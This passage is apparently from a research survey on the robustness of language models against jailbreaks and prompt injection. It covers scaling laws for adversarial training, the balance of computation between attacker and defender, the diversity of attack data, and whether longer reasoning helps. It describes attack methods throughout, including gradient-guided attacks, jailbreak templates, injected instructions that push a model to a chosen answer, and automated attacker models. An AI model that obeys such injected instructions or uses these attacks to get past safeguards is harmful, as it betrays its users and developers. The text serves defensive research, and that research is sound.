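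Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more computation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used Howe and colleagues' data to estimate how much adversarial training eight Pythia models needed before attacks on the spam task succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. The number of training examples was proportional to N^(−0.42) and the computation to N^0.60, where N is the number of weights in the model. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 38 per cent as many examples and four times as much computation. Adversarial training took about 0.3 per cent as much computation as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03 per cent for the largest.

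The larger Pythia models needed fewer examples, but not because they had more pretraining data, since all the models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens of general text. The result resembles the sparse parity experiments, in which wider networks learned from smaller training sets. A small model that is still fragile after a certain number of examples may therefore have enough information but be unable to use it.

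The exact rates are uncertain because the training schedule changed with model size. The smallest model was trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that slowly grew stronger, while the largest was trained for five. For the four smallest models, which shared a schedule, the 95 per cent interval for the computation exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The results also depended heavily on the attack used in training. After training on randomly chosen tokens, no model reached the 10 per cent target against the gradient-guided attack.

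### The cost of attack and defence

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain a 2 per cent success rate with less than double the computation. Attackers therefore gain if both sides double their computation. With larger models, the attacker needed more computation for a given amount of adversarial training. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

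The benefit of size also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 models on half of a set of harmful requests. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights multiplied the computation by 20 for a gradient-guided attack, but by less than three for ready-made prompt templates. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model rather than from better judgement, since each query to a model 14 times as large takes about 14 times as much computation. After ten attempts, the templates still worked on 94 per cent of requests to the largest model.

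The same study gives evidence that training choices affect robustness. It tested four versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, saved at successive stages of training. Templates worked on every request to the initial version and on 50 per cent after training on example answers. After two further stages, which used preferences between pairs of answers and then automatically checked tasks, they worked on 90 per cent. An efficient method had already produced the more robust version, so a limit on data or computation can't explain the increase.

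### More adversarial data

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the amount of adversarial training data for a language model while holding computation fixed. Such an experiment would correspond to Prach and Lampert's tests on subsets of CIFAR-10.

The closest evidence is a comparison of two training sets in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used two automated methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful prompt injections against two models, then trained each model on each collection. They tried both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for finishing the user's task without following the injected instructions. The last two columns give the success rate of the strongest of three new attacks.

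| Model | Training method | Attacks collected by RL-Hammer and PISmith | Success after training on RL-Hammer's set | Success after training on PISmith's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 4,282 and 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | 4,282 and 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 1,671 and 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B | Fine-tuning | 1,671 and 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

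The larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, and only the first difference is large. The sets also came from different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

*PIPETTE* attributes this to both methods repeatedly rewording a few strategies. If so, the extra attacks would add little new information, much like altered copies of the same photographs. A third method rewarded new strategies, and adaptive attacks defeated the resulting models at most 10 per cent of the time. That experiment also changed how the models were trained, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

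OpenAI has taken the opposite approach and increased everything at once. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that collections of known attacks are too small, so models overfit to the patterns in them. They trained an attacking model against a changing group of defenders, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the robustness carried over, they trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half, along with whole areas of work such as programming tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50 per cent to 89 per cent of these held-out attacks. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time.

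Like synthetic images, these attacks came from computation rather than from people. In smaller experiments, defenders became more robust when trained against an attacker that kept learning than when trained against a fixed one. This fits the view that better use of computation can make up for a shortage of collected attacks. But the attacker also had many new environments to learn from, each with its own rules for judging whether an attack worked, so data and computation increased together.

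### Computation at answer time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer or user can let it reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker put instructions on a web page.

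Forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the three middle levels were about equal.

The exceptions were mostly tasks without a clear right answer. When an attacker could freely reword a harmful request, longer reasoning made little difference, because some versions no longer clearly broke the policy. Longer reasoning was also sometimes unproductive, since at a given setting, the 5 per cent of answers with the most reasoning were usually more vulnerable than typical ones.

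In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, with limits from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The table combines some of their results with two results from the o1 models.

| Attack | Model | Success with least reasoning | Success with most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray instructions in a document | QwQ-32B | About 65% | About 25% |
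| Attempts to extract a secret | QwQ-32B | About 40% | About 20% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | About 30% | About 30% |
| Jailbreaks that worked at another reasoning level | o1-preview | 36% | 19% |
| Altered images | o1 with vision | 46% | 39% |

The gains depend on who can see the reasoning. Wu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in the intermediate steps. By that standard, one model's robustness to stray instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. If every token has a probability of at least p of containing such content, the chance that it appears within L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 0.0001, this lower bound is 1 per cent after 100 tokens and 80 per cent after 16,000.

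The last row of the table suggests another limit. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model fairly robust to the kind of input it receives. They told models that read both images and text to ignore any writing in a picture, then altered the picture to make the models produce a chosen sentence. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training but didn't protect a model with no such training. Another model gained little from longer reasoning until they adversarially trained the part that processes images.

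### Measurements from 2026

Longer reasoning seems to make some newer models only slightly more resistant to prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 19.4 per cent of single attempts at low reasoning effort, 18.3 per cent at medium and 17.6 per cent at high. These rates are far above the 4 per cent in OpenAI's own exercise, so the choice of attacker and tasks can affect the success rate more than the reasoning setting does.

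VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from Anthropic that show no benefit from reasoning once other defences are in place. With safeguards on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent, and in a more general test 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

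Reasoning doesn't reliably compensate for accidental errors in text either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), working step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42 to 90 per cent. When the problems contained typing errors, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was only 70 per cent. Typing errors are among the closest textual equivalents of a small change to an image, although these weren't chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible.

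### Whether robust decisions are costly to compute

If a robust classifier exists but takes many steps to run, a model that answers immediately may not have enough steps to apply it, and longer reasoning would help.

The arithmetic task shows why a gain from reasoning isn't enough to establish that the robust decision is computationally hard. A program of a few lines could delete the marked section and solve the problem, so the robust decision takes very little computation. The models that failed with little reasoning must have failed for another reason, probably because they didn't reliably apply a simple instruction. Wu and colleagues explain their results similarly. Their prompts told the models not to follow other instructions in the document, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice that instruction and comply.

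Deciding whether a request is safe to answer is more likely to take substantial computation when the model has to infer the request's purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined several pieces of information. The share of safe responses rose from 72 per cent at low reasoning effort to 91 per cent at medium and 92 per cent at high. Most of the improvement came from moderate extra computation, and the improvement was larger when the purpose took more steps to infer.

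Such gains are evidence against cryptographic hardness for the inputs concerned. A 160-fold increase in reasoning tokens, from 100 to 16,000, would be enough to guess only about seven more bits of a 128-bit secret key. The o1 models also had no adversarial training for the tasks, so they must already have learned whatever they used to resist the attacks. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a prompt filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt, but their proofs concern deliberately built inputs, not natural text.
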